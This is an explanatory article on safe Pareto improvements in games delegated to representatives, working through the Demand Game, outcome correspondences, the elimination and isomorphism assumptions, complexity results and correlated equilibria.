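# Which Pareto-improving payoffs can be reached safely when a game is delegated

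## Delegated games and what makes an improvement safe

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the instructions players give their representatives that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the representatives would otherwise have done. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for people who delegate a hard strategic decision to someone they trust but cannot predict what that person will decide. These people can know that they have improved on the original game without knowing how it would have gone.

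### The Demand Game

Their running example is a quarrel between two invented countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a desert that lies between them. Nobody wanted the desert until geologists found oil there. Each country now has to settle two things, whether to raise an army and whether to demand the land, and that makes four possible actions:

- DM, "demand with military": invade and annex the desert.
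- RM, "refrain with military": leave the desert to the other side, but build defences at home.
- DL, "demand with leader": send only the head of state to claim the desert.
- RL, "refrain with leader": neither claim the desert nor arm.

A normal-form game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility for each player at every combination of actions. Each combination is an outcome, and the players' utilities at that outcome form its payoff vector. In the table below, Aliceland picks the row, Bobbesia picks the column, and Aliceland's utility comes first.

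| | Bobbesia: DM | Bobbesia: RM | Bobbesia: DL | Bobbesia: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: DM** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: RM** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries invade, the war is devastating and each gets −3. If only one country arms, it can invade its unarmed neighbour, so it gets 5 and the neighbour gets −5.

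One action strictly dominates another if it gives its player a higher utility against everything the other side might do. Here, both military actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones. For example, choosing DM over DL gives Aliceland −3 instead of −5, 2 instead of −5, 5 instead of 1, or 5 instead of 2, depending on the other side's action. So a competent player will arm, which leaves only the outcomes in the top left corner, where both sides are armed and each either demands or refrains.

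That corner has the structure of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The corner has two Nash equilibria in which neither country randomises. Either Aliceland demands and Bobbesia refrains, for payoffs of (2, 0), or the reverse, for (0, 2). Each country prefers the equilibrium in which it demands, and if each acts on that preference, both demand and there is a war.

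One payoff vector is a Pareto improvement on another if no player gets less from it, and a strict one if at least one player also gets more. (Many texts use the term only for the strict case, but Oesterheld and Conitzer include equality, which keeps the later definitions short.) Among the four military outcomes, only war can be strictly improved on. The other three each have utilities that add up to 2, the highest total in the table, so neither country can gain without the other losing.

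### Handing the game to representatives

Each of the two parliaments appoints a commission, one led by Alice and the other by Bob, and tells it to make whatever demands it thinks best for the country. The parliaments could give a narrower order, such as "play DM", but they trust the commissions' judgement more than their own. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives want exactly what their instructions tell them to want, whereas economists who study delegation usually worry about agents with interests of their own. The representatives might be people whose contracts pay them according to the outcome, or software agents with publicly verifiable goals. In either case, each side can see the other's instructions, and the representatives cannot make further commitments or delegate again.

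The default is what happens when the parliaments tell their representatives, Alice and Bob, to play the original game as best they can. The parliaments cannot be sure what the outcome will be. Alice and Bob may be brilliant strategists, but skill alone does not determine which of the two lopsided equilibria they should settle on, and war remains possible.

A standard way to quantify that possibility is to use the corner game's third equilibrium, in which both sides randomise. Suppose Bobbesia's side demands with probability q. Aliceland's side then expects −3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 5q from demanding and 1 − q from refraining. It is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives q = 1/4. By symmetry, each side demands with probability 1/4 and expects 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. War then occurs with probability 1/16, each one-sided annexation with probability 3/16, and mutual restraint with probability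 9/16.

Oesterheld and Conitzer decline to rely on symmetry to predict the outcome, although the game is symmetric and this is its only symmetric equilibrium. They chose a symmetric game only to keep the example simple, and games in general are not symmetric. They grant that some games have one equilibrium that stands out to everybody, but argue that in many games it is unclear which equilibrium the representatives should play. Their later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), calls equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". It would also be odd for the parliaments to compute the default, since they delegated because they could not, or would not, evaluate the game themselves.

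### Better on average, or better every time

Suppose the parliaments accept the forecast anyway. The default then gives each of them 0.75 on average, while ordering both commissions to play RM gives each a certain 1. Both gain on average, but not in every case. If the default would have led Aliceland to demand and Bobbesia to yield, Aliceland would have received 2, so the order leaves it worse off by 1.

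A payoff vector of this kind is called an unsafe improvement. It gives everyone more than the default does in expectation, but it may give someone less than a particular default outcome would. Whether a plan is safe depends on which outcomes the default can produce with positive probability (its support), not on how likely each one is. The order to refrain would be safe if war and mutual restraint were the only possible defaults, but it is unsafe because the support also includes the one-sided annexations.

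Both sides have to agree on a forecast before they can agree that an unsafe improvement is an improvement. Suppose each parliament is confident in its own commission and sees a 90 per cent chance of winning the desert outright and a 10 per cent chance of war. Each then values the default at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. An agreement would have to provide 3 in total to satisfy both, but no outcome of the Demand Game provides more than 2, so every possible settlement looks like a loss to at least one parliament. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, give an example with the same structure, a dispute over a sea passage opened by melting ice. The winner of a standoff gets 5 and both countries expect roughly that, but the highest total on offer is 7.

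In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) distinguish three obstacles here. First, it may be unclear how the game would go. Second, the players' forecasts may conflict, as in the calculation above. Third, even players whose private forecasts are compatible have a reason to misreport them, because a player who claims to expect victory can ask for more. More power to make binding promises does not remove any of these obstacles. Results known as folk theorems show that, with suitable commitments, players can sustain as an equilibrium any feasible payoff vector that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. But the players still have to pick one of the many possible agreements, and they may need to know what the default is to see that the agreement beats it.

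The problem disappears when the default is predictable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection strictly dominates cooperation, so competent representatives will both defect. With Oesterheld and Conitzer's numbers, that gives (2, 2), while mutual cooperation gives (3, 3). Because the support contains only one outcome, improving on it on average is the same as improving on it every time. The original players can tell their representatives to cooperate if the other side has submitted the identical instruction and to defect otherwise. The Demand Game is harder because its support is larger and includes two outcomes that are each the best one of the countries can get when both sides are armed.

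### The definition

Γ is the original game, **u** is the original players' utilities, and Π(Γ) is the outcome that the representatives produce when they play Γ. Oesterheld and Conitzer treat Π(Γ) as a random variable to represent the original players' uncertainty about it, but they don't require the players to know its distribution. The original players may instead have their representatives play a game Γˢ, in which each representative chooses from a subset of the original actions and pursues utilities assigned by the original players, which may differ from **u**.

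Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if

**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for every player. It is a strict SPI if, in addition, for at least one player i,

uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) > uᵢ(Π(Γ)) with positive probability.

Both sides of the inequality use the original utilities **u**, so they measure how the countries fare, regardless of what Alice and Bob have been told to care about.

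The condition is demanding because of a view about how to choose without probabilities. Following the economist Frank Knight, decision theorists distinguish risk, where one can attach probabilities to what might happen, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where one cannot. A parliament that has several models of how its representatives think, but no idea how likely each model is, cannot compare instructions by their average payoffs. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, the only widely accepted reason it then has to prefer one instruction to another is dominance, which means that the instruction does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. An SPI is an instruction that passes this test for all the original players together.

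Each model has to cover both games, because certainty in the definition concerns a pair of outcomes, the one the representatives reach in Γˢ and the one they would have reached in Γ. Knowing the range of possible results in each game is rarely enough. If the new game can end at (0, 2) and the old one could have ended at (2, 0), the ranges alone don't rule out that Aliceland loses 2. To rule that out, the players need some belief about how play in one game corresponds to play in the other. The belief can be qualitative, for instance that if Alice would have demanded in the old game, she will also demand in the new one. Such a belief is much weaker than a forecast, and two parliaments that disagree about who would win can easily share it.

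*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses a wider definition. An SPI is any transformation of the players' strategies that, for every combination of strategies, leaves every player at least as well off as the original strategies would, and for at least one combination leaves some player better off. In one of the paper's examples, two parties who would by default go to war over a territory tell their delegates to accept a lottery instead, which awards the land to each side with the probability that it would have won the war. DiGiovanni and colleagues also note that a player might refuse an SPI beforehand for fear of losing bargaining power, even though it makes everyone at least as well off after the fact. Whether a player should accept depends on what that player believes the others will do in response.

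### Leaders instead of armies

For the Demand Game there is an SPI that uses nothing but the actions already in the table. Both parliaments tell their commissions to raise no army and to choose only between DL and RL. They also tell them to treat a clash of the two leaders as if it were war, at −3 each, although the countries themselves value that clash at (1, 1). Alice and Bob therefore face this game:

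| | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Apart from its labels, this game is identical to the part of the original that contains only the military actions. If representatives ignore strictly dominated actions and play games of identical structure in the same way, they will send a leader to demand the desert in exactly the cases where they would have sent an army to do so. The next table compares the countries' actual payoffs.

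| Default outcome | Default payoffs | New outcome | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | −3, −3 | DL, DL | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 |

Both countries gain 4 in the first row, and the other three rows do not change. The new game is therefore an SPI, and it is strict as long as war had some chance of happening. The parliament that was sure of victory can sign, since it keeps its payoff of 2 if it was right.

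The plan fails without the pretended −3. If Alice and Bob valued the leaders' clash at its true (1, 1), DL would strictly dominate RL: it gives 1 instead of 0 against a demand and 2 instead of 1 against restraint. Both would always demand, and the result would always be (1, 1), as under the order to refrain, and unsafe for the same reason. The representatives will divide the desert as they would have done only if they still want to avoid the clash.

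Each parliament also has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would face an army and end up at −5. One workable instruction is to play the new game if the other side has submitted the same instruction, and to play DM otherwise. A country that breaks away then meets an invading army and gets at most 0, which is also the least that either country can get from the new game. It is harder to meet the requirement that each side be able to verify that the other's representative really pursues the assigned utilities. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that this takes a good deal of insight into how the representative decides, and that such insight seems out of reach when the decision is made in the minds of people with a stake in the result.

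If the randomising equilibrium was the right forecast, war had a chance of 1/16. The plan adds 4 to each country's payoff when war would have occurred, so each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The unsafe order to refrain gave the same (1, 1). In this case, the countries lose nothing on average by insisting on safety, and they no longer need the forecast in order to agree. Nothing so far implies that the same holds in other games, or that other points above the default can be reached safely. Much will depend on whether the players may replace each default outcome only with the game's own outcomes, as here, or also with lotteries over them. The general question is which payoff vectors the original players can reach safely from a given default, and which they can reach only if they are willing to act on a forecast.

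## Safe improvements that use only the game's own actions

The leaders' plan is safe only if the commissions send a leader to claim the desert exactly when they would have sent an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a link between play in two games an outcome correspondence. They use it to prove that the plan works and to find which other games allow a plan of this kind, in which the representatives may choose only from the game's existing actions. Games without strictly dominated actions allow almost no such plans.

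### Beliefs that link two games

Let Φ be a rule that assigns to each outcome a of a game Γ a set Φ(a) of outcomes of another game Γ′. Oesterheld and Conitzer write Γ ∼Φ Γ′ if

Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

If the representatives would produce a in Γ, they would produce some member of Φ(a) in Γ′. Smaller sets make the belief more informative. If every Φ(a) contains all the outcomes of Γ′, the relation holds between any two games and is useless. If Φ(a) is empty, the representatives never produce a in Γ, because their outcome in Γ′ would then have to belong to an empty set.

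Players can combine such beliefs. If Φ links Γ to Γ′ and Ψ links Γ′ to a third game, then applying Φ and then Ψ links Γ to the third game. Players can also invert a correspondence, or weaken it by adding outcomes to the sets it assigns.

A subset game of Γ is a restricted game with assigned utilities, such as Γˢ in the definition of an SPI. A correspondence Φ from Γ to Γˢ is Pareto-improving if, for every outcome a of Γ, every outcome in Φ(a) gives each original player at least as much as a does. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if some Pareto-improving correspondence links Γ to Γˢ.

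Suppose such a correspondence Φ exists. If the default would have produced outcome a, the representatives reach a member of Φ(a) in Γˢ. Every member of Φ(a) is at least as good as a for everyone, so Γˢ is an SPI. Conversely, suppose Γˢ is an SPI, and let Φ(a) be the set of all outcomes of Γˢ that are at least as good as a for everyone. By the definition of an SPI, the result in Γˢ always falls into this set, so Φ is a correspondence, and it is Pareto-improving by construction.

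The converse nearly restates the definition, so the theorem alone is not enough to find SPIs. To find one, the players need grounds for believing in a particular correspondence, and these grounds must not depend on a forecast of either game.

### Two assumptions and a proof

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose two assumptions. Under the elimination assumption, representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and deleting such an action from the game does not change what they do. The claim about deletion is separate, since it excludes, for example, a representative who favours an action because it dominates many others. Since players can chain correspondences, they can delete dominated actions repeatedly until none are left, and the order of deletion does not affect the final reduced game.

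Game theorists have rarely questioned repeated elimination, and no Nash equilibrium uses an action that it removes. But repeated elimination requires that the representatives play only once and cannot commit themselves. Two people who face the same Prisoner's Dilemma every week may have good reasons to cooperate, even though defection dominates in each round.

The isomorphism assumption concerns games that contain no strictly dominated actions. Two games are isomorphic if one can match each player's actions in one game with that player's actions in the other, one to one, so that for every outcome a and every player i

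uᵢ(a) = λᵢ · uᵢ′(Φ(a)) + cᵢ, with λᵢ > 0.

Multiplying a player's utility by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the player's preferences, including those between lotteries. The two games are therefore the same problem under different labels, and representatives are assumed to solve both in the same way. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten discussed a similar requirement in their work on equilibrium selection.

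The proof for the Demand Game takes four steps.

1. The parliaments apply elimination four times, removing DL and RL for each side. The resulting correspondence sends each of the four military outcomes to itself and the other twelve outcomes to the empty set.
2. They compare what remains with the leaders' game, matching DM with DL and RM with RL. Under the assigned utilities, the two tables are identical, so λ = 1 and c = 0 for both players. Neither table contains a dominated action, since demanding is better than refraining against restraint (2 instead of 1) and worse against a demand (−3 instead of 0). The isomorphism assumption therefore applies.
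3. They chain the two correspondences. War now corresponds to the clash of leaders, an armed annexation to an unarmed one, and armed restraint to unarmed restraint.
4. They compare the linked outcomes using their own utilities. The first pair rises from (−3, −3) to (1, 1) and the others stay the same. The correspondence is Pareto-improving, so the leaders' game is an SPI.

### Whether the assumptions hold up

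Oesterheld and Conitzer show that their two assumptions about how people play games don't contradict each other by describing representatives who satisfy both. Each representative owns a book in which every page shows a game without dominated actions and recommends an action. Every game without dominated actions is isomorphic to the game on exactly one page. To play a game, a representative deletes the dominated actions, finds the page that matches what is left, translates the labels and follows the recommendation.

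Such a representative satisfies the elimination assumption, because removing a dominated action from a game doesn't change the page it leads to. It also satisfies the isomorphism assumption, because isomorphic games lead to the same page. For games where random play makes sense, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, the printer can choose the recommendation at random in advance.

The argument holds even if the advice is bad. Alice's and Bob's books may differ, and both may recommend a demand on the page for Chicken. The two assumptions therefore allow representatives who go to war every time. The parliaments need an argument that allows this, because it has to hold whatever the default is.

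It would be tempting to let players delete weakly dominated actions as well. An action is weakly dominated if some other action never does worse and does better at least once. A standard kind of example shows what goes wrong:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. Deleting T makes R weakly dominate L for the column player, so R remains. Deleting B instead makes L weakly dominate R, so L remains. A version of the elimination assumption for weak dominance would allow both deletions, so the column player's representative would have to play R with certainty and also L with certainty, which is impossible.

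Letting players also delete actions that a randomised strategy strictly dominates is harmless, because the order of deletion does not matter there either. The 2022 version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper discusses another harmless extension, merging duplicate actions. Suppose Aliceland has an extra action DM′ whose payoffs equal those of DM against both of Bobbesia's military actions and differ slightly against the unarmed ones. Three of Aliceland's actions now survive elimination, but it still has only two unarmed actions to replace them with. The two assumptions then yield no SPI except leaving the game unchanged. If the players may also merge duplicates, the leaders' plan can be proved safe again. A strategically irrelevant detail in a game's description can therefore determine whether its players can prove that a plan is safe.

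The assumption is only that some isomorphism between the two games describes how play carries over, because games with symmetric actions can have several. For example, Rock-Paper-Scissors is isomorphic to itself if one replaces Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock. If every isomorphism described how play carries over, representatives who play Rock would also have to play Paper in the same game. The players don't need to know which isomorphism is the right one, because if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, all of them are.

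For the same reason, the assumption covers only games without dominated actions. Suppose two copies of Rock-Paper-Scissors each have an additional, dominated option to resign and pay the opponent ten dollars if the opponent has played one particular action. If that action is Rock in the first copy and Paper in the second, the only isomorphism from the first to the second matches Rock with Paper. It would be odd if options that nobody takes determined how the rest of the game is played.

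A more practical objection comes from focal points, which the economist Thomas Schelling introduced. People who have to coordinate often succeed because one option stands out by name or custom, even though the payoffs do not distinguish it. Games that differ only in their labels may therefore be played differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that such context belongs in the description of the game. Where it matters, the assumption either does not apply or requires the players to translate the context together with the actions. They do not formalise this, and assume there is no relevant context.

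The reply keeps the assumption intact, but the parliaments still have to be confident that their commissions will treat an unarmed claim the same way as an armed one. If Aliceland's leaders have a reputation for never backing down in person, a commission that would have kept its army at home might still send the leader to demand the desert. Bobbesia could then end up 2 worse off than under the default, where it would have annexed the desert unopposed.

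### Deriving improvements from a list of assumptions

In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer separate the reasoning from these two assumptions. They consider someone who chooses which of several games Alice and Bob will play, and who may hold any beliefs about how the outcomes of these games correspond. One example uses three versions of Chicken. The second is the first without a dominated action, and the payoffs in the third are twice those in the second plus 4. Combining the correspondence between the first and second games with the one between the second and third shows that both players do better in the third game than in the first, whichever outcome they would have reached in the first. Here Alice and Bob care about the real payoffs, not utilities that someone has assigned them.

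The paper treats each game as a variable, its outcomes as the variable's values, and each correspondence as a constraint on two variables. Computer scientists call this a binary constraint structure and use it for problems such as colouring a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. An assignment selects one outcome for every game, and an assignment that satisfies all the constraints describes one way the representatives might behave across all the games. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good in every such assignment. "Good" here is judged by the person who chooses the game, who may favour one player or have aims other than benefiting the players.

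Deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete for an arbitrary list of beliefs. One permitted assignment in which the new game turns out worse is enough to show that it isn't a safe improvement, but showing that it is one requires ruling out every such assignment, and there may be exponentially many.

Players would more naturally reason step by step, by chaining and reversing correspondences. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a rule, absent from their earlier paper, that if two correspondences link the same two games, the outcome must satisfy both. Even with this rule, step-by-step reasoning can miss improvements. An analogy is colouring a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Three colours are not enough for four countries that all border one another. But any two of the countries can take any two different colours, and a colour is always left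 for a third, so someone who checks three countries at a time never notices a problem. Their later paper builds the same pattern into a collection of games where a safe improvement exists but the rules cannot derive it.

With more ordinary beliefs, this does not happen. Suppose one can rank the outcomes of each game so that, whenever a correspondence permits two pairs of outcomes, it also permits the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. Constraints with this property are called max-closed, and for them the rules find everything that follows, in polynomial time. The elimination and isomorphism assumptions are max-closed. (The 2025 paper weakens the isomorphism assumption for symmetric games: each action may correspond to any action that some isomorphism matches it with. For two copies of Rock-Paper-Scissors, this excludes nothing.)

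Two other assumptions in the paper have the property. The first is that representatives play a Nash equilibrium in which neither randomises, if the game has one. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this questionable when there are several. The second concerns games like the Stag Hunt, in which both players can earn 8 through an ambitious action or 7 through a cautious one, and a player who is ambitious alone does badly. The assumption is that if a change in the payoffs makes only the ambitious action more attractive, a representative who would have chosen it before will still choose it, while one who would have been cautious may choose either action. This assumption does not match outcomes one to one, but it can be combined with the others.

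### Every cell has to land on a better cell

Once the players rely only on elimination and isomorphism, the possible SPIs have a simple form. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that one can rearrange any chain of the two assumptions so that the players first reduce the game completely and then apply a single isomorphism. If every player can restrict and redirect a representative, a search for SPIs comes down to the following:

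- Delete dominated actions until none are left.
- Assign to each player's surviving actions distinct actions of the same player in the original game.
- Check that every cell of the reduced table lands on a cell that is at least as good for everyone.

The utilities are not a problem, because the players can always tell their representatives to value the new cells as they would have valued the old ones. The last step is difficult because the players can only move whole rows and columns. Each move affects several outcomes, so they cannot choose a replacement for each outcome separately.

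In the Demand Game, each country has two surviving actions to assign to two different actions out of four, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 ways per country and 144 in total. An annexation by Aliceland, worth (2, 0), can map only to a cell worth at least that much to both countries, which means either the armed or the unarmed annexation by Aliceland. The same holds for Bobbesia. If one annexation stays armed and the other becomes unarmed, war maps to a cell where only one country is armed, and the unarmed country gets −5 instead of −3. So either both annexations stay armed or both become unarmed. Only two of the 144 assignments leave neither country worse off in any outcome, and one of those two leaves the game unchanged.

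Without the leaders, the military corner is the whole game. This is plain Chicken, which has no dominated actions. Each annexation is worth more to its winner than any other cell, so it has to stay where it is. This fixes both rows and both columns, so war stays as well. Turning war into mutual restraint and leaving the rest alone would help, but it would send two cells of the reduced table to the same cell, which a one-to-one assignment of rows and columns does not allow.

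The same failure occurs beyond Chicken, in every game without strictly dominated actions. No actions are eliminated in such a game, so matching actions one to one only rearranges the cells of the table. Each player's total over all cells stays the same, so if no cell gets worse for a player, none can get better. The two assumptions therefore never yield a strict SPI by matching actions in these games. Any gain has to come from outcomes that competent representatives would have ruled out, such as the meetings between two unarmed countries.

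Plans that need no matching are an exception. In the Stag Hunt above, mutual ambition yields (8, 8), which is at least as good for both players as every other outcome. It is therefore safe to order the representatives to play it, whatever they would otherwise have done. Chicken has no such outcome, because no cell is at least as good for both countries as each of the two annexations.

### When only one player can commit

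The leaders' plan requires both countries to bind their commissions. Some games have an SPI that needs only one player's commitment. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such an SPI unilateral, meaning that all the other players keep their full sets of actions and their real utilities. Their example is the Complicated Temptation Game, in which two players each deploy a robot. Each robot works on project 1 or project 2, and both do better if they choose the same one. The robots also share a resource, which robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can give in to the temptation to take as much of the resource as possible (T) or refrain (R). Robot 2 can control access tightly (C) or leave it free (F).

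| | F1 | F2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **T2** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **R1** | 3, 5 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **R2** | 2, 2 | 5, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both T actions strictly dominate both R actions for player 1. Once the R actions are removed, both C actions strictly dominate both F actions for player 2. This leaves the robots with the top right corner of the game, which dominance cannot solve because player 1 does best if both work on project 2 and player 2 does best if both work on project 1.

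Player 1 now restricts robot 1 to R1 and R2. Against these, free access strictly dominates control, so player 2 needs no instruction to stop policing the resource. But player 1 also has to adjust robot 1's payoffs. Its real payoffs in the bottom left corner are 3 and 3 in one row and 2 and 5 in the other, which cannot be rescaled into the 2, 1, 1 and 4 of the top right corner. Without this adjustment, the robots might choose a different project. If the default was project 1, worth 4 to player 2, and the robots now chose project 2, player 2 would get only 3.

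So player 1 tells robot 1 to value the four cells at 2, 1, 1 and 4, as in the original corner. Player 2's real payoffs there are 5, 2, 2 and 3, each exactly 1 more than before. The two corners are now isomorphic, and each default outcome has a counterpart:

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | New outcome | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, C1 | 2, 4 | R1, F1 | 3, 5 |
| T1, C2 | 1, 1 | R1, F2 | 3, 2 |
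| T2, C1 | 1, 1 | R2, F1 | 2, 2 |
| T2, C2 | 4, 2 | R2, F2 | 5, 3 |

Both players gain in every row. Player 2 does not need to delegate, and can choose an action personally after seeing what player 1 has told robot 1. But the game must also be one where player 2's utilities already match between the two corners, because nobody rewrites them.

If only player 1 can commit, safety may seem unnecessary, since player 1 could simply order R2. Player 2's best reply is F2, and player 1 then gets 5, the most the safe plan could bring. Player 2 gets 3, which is less than under a default of project 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this analysis for many situations, but they doubt that the other side will always give in. In the Ultimatum Game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. In standard theory, the second person should accept almost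 nothing, yet in experiments people often end up with an equal split. The second person may be bound by a sense of fairness or want a reputation for resisting coercion. Somebody who punishes unfair commitments has no reason to punish an SPI, and gains from being known to accept SPIs.

### How hard it is to find one

Deciding whether a game has a non-trivial SPI that follows from the two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. The same holds if the SPI has to be strict, or unilateral. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, because a computer can check an assignment of the surviving actions just by comparing the cells. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no algorithm solves all their instances in polynomial time unless P = NP.

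Oesterheld and Conitzer prove the hardness by reduction from subgraph isomorphism, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network of points and arrows contains a copy of a smaller network. The proof represents each network as a table with a row and a column for each point, with 1 where an arrow runs from the row's point to the column's point and 0 elsewhere. It uses these tables as player 1's payoffs and combines them into one game, built much like the Complicated Temptation Game. The actions in the smaller network's table survive elimination, while those in the larger network's table are eliminated.

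A safe plan has to map the smaller table into the larger one without lowering any payoff. Each 1 represents an arrow in a graph and cannot map to a 0, so every arrow has to map to an arrow. Higher payoffs for both players on the diagonal force rows and columns to be mapped in the same way, and some additional actions rule out unwanted mappings. The game then has a non-trivial SPI exactly when the larger graph contains a copy of the smaller one. A fast method for finding SPIs would therefore also be a fast method for finding subgraphs.

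Reducing the game takes only polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the surviving actions. Let m be the number of actions in the original game, counted over all players, and l the number that survive. Each surviving action can be mapped to at most m actions, so there are at most mˡ assignments, and Oesterheld and Conitzer give a bound of O(mˡ) for the whole search. In the Demand Game, m = 8 and l = 4, which gives 4,096. The actual number is 144, and the bound is higher because it includes assignments that map one country's actions to another's. If l stays at 4, doubling m multiplies the bound by 16. With 40 actions of which 20 survive, the bound is about 10³². Large games are thus manageable as long as dominance removes nearly all the actions.

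These results apply to games written out as full payoff tables. For games described more compactly, for example by logical formulas, even finding the dominated actions can be hard, and Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that finding SPIs becomes harder still. Listing all the SPIs of a game may be impractical however the game is described, since there can be exponentially many.

The original proof covered only SPIs derivable with the earlier paper's rules, leaving open whether the two assumptions imply others. The 2025 paper shows that they do not, because the assumptions are max-closed. Deciding whether the assumptions imply an SPI is therefore still NP-complete. This does not conflict with the fast algorithm for max-closed beliefs, because that algorithm's running time depends on the number of games compared. Players who may restrict actions and assign utilities freely have infinitely many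 subset games to choose from, and even the relevant ones can be far too many to list.

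## How correlated play and mediators enlarge the set of feasible payoffs

Plain Chicken has no spare outcomes, so matching actions with other actions cannot improve it. But if players can randomise together, they can also aim for averages of several cells in the payoff table, which gives them many more payoff vectors to agree on.

### The feasible set

A correlated strategy is a probability distribution over the outcomes of a game, which the players carry out together. If it assigns probability p(a) to each outcome a, the expected payoff vector is

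Σ p(a) · **u**(a), summed over all outcomes a.

The feasible set C contains every payoff vector that the players can get in this way. It is the convex hull of the game's payoff vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them all. With two players, if each outcome is a nail in a board, C is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the nails. The Pareto frontier is the part of C's edge where neither player can gain without the other losing.

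Players who randomise independently usually cannot reach all of C. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

| | Opera | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Boxing** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the first player goes to the opera with probability p and the second, independently, with probability q. The first expects 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the second expects pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). These are equal only if pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which means q = 1 − p. Each player then expects 3p(1 − p), which is at most 0.75, at p = 1/2. If they instead toss one coin to decide where both go, each expects 1.5. Their payoffs add up to 3 whenever they meet, and they always meet if they share a coin but only half the time if each tosses their own.

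C is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Players who mix independently can reach (2, 1) and (1, 2) but no other point on the edge between them, because every other point on that edge requires the players to randomize over which event they attend and still always meet.

The definition of C assumes that an outcome is worth the same however the players arrive at it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this assumption may fail in the story behind Chicken. The drivers win their friends' admiration by accepting a grave risk, and might not win it if they had arranged beforehand who would swerve.

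### Three levels of correlation

How much of C the players can use depends on what keeps them to the plan. The following version of Chicken shows the differences.

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two equilibria without randomisation, one player dares and the other swerves. If a public coin toss chooses between these equilibria, each player gets (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 on average, and neither wants to disobey the coin. In the third equilibrium, each player independently swerves with probability 2/3. Each then gets about 4.67 on average, slightly more than with the coin toss, even though they crash one time in nine.

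In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that players can often do better if each of them learns only part of the plan. Suppose a mediator draws an outcome from a distribution μ that everybody knows, and tells each player in private which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

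where the sum runs over the other players' possible actions a₋ᵢ. In words, nobody gains by ignoring a recommendation, even after working out what it reveals about the recommendations to the others.

In Chicken, let the mediator choose mutual swerving with probability α, each outcome in which only one player swerves with probability β, and a crash with probability γ. For a player who hears "swerve", the other player's recommendation is "swerve" with weight α and "dare" with weight β. Obeying is worth 6α + 2β and daring is worth 7α, so the player obeys if α ≤ 2β. Similarly, a player who hears "dare" obeys if 7β ≥ 6β + 2γ, or γ ≤ β/2. Each player's expected payoff is 6α + 9β. Under these conditions, it is highest when γ = 0, α = 1/2 and β = 1/4, which gives each player 5.25. The recommendations must be private, because if both players knew the mediator had chosen mutual swerving, each would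 dare.

Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a weaker requirement in 1978. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear their recommendations. A player who refuses must pick one fixed action without hearing the recommendation, while the others follow theirs. The distribution of recommendations only has to make refusal unprofitable.

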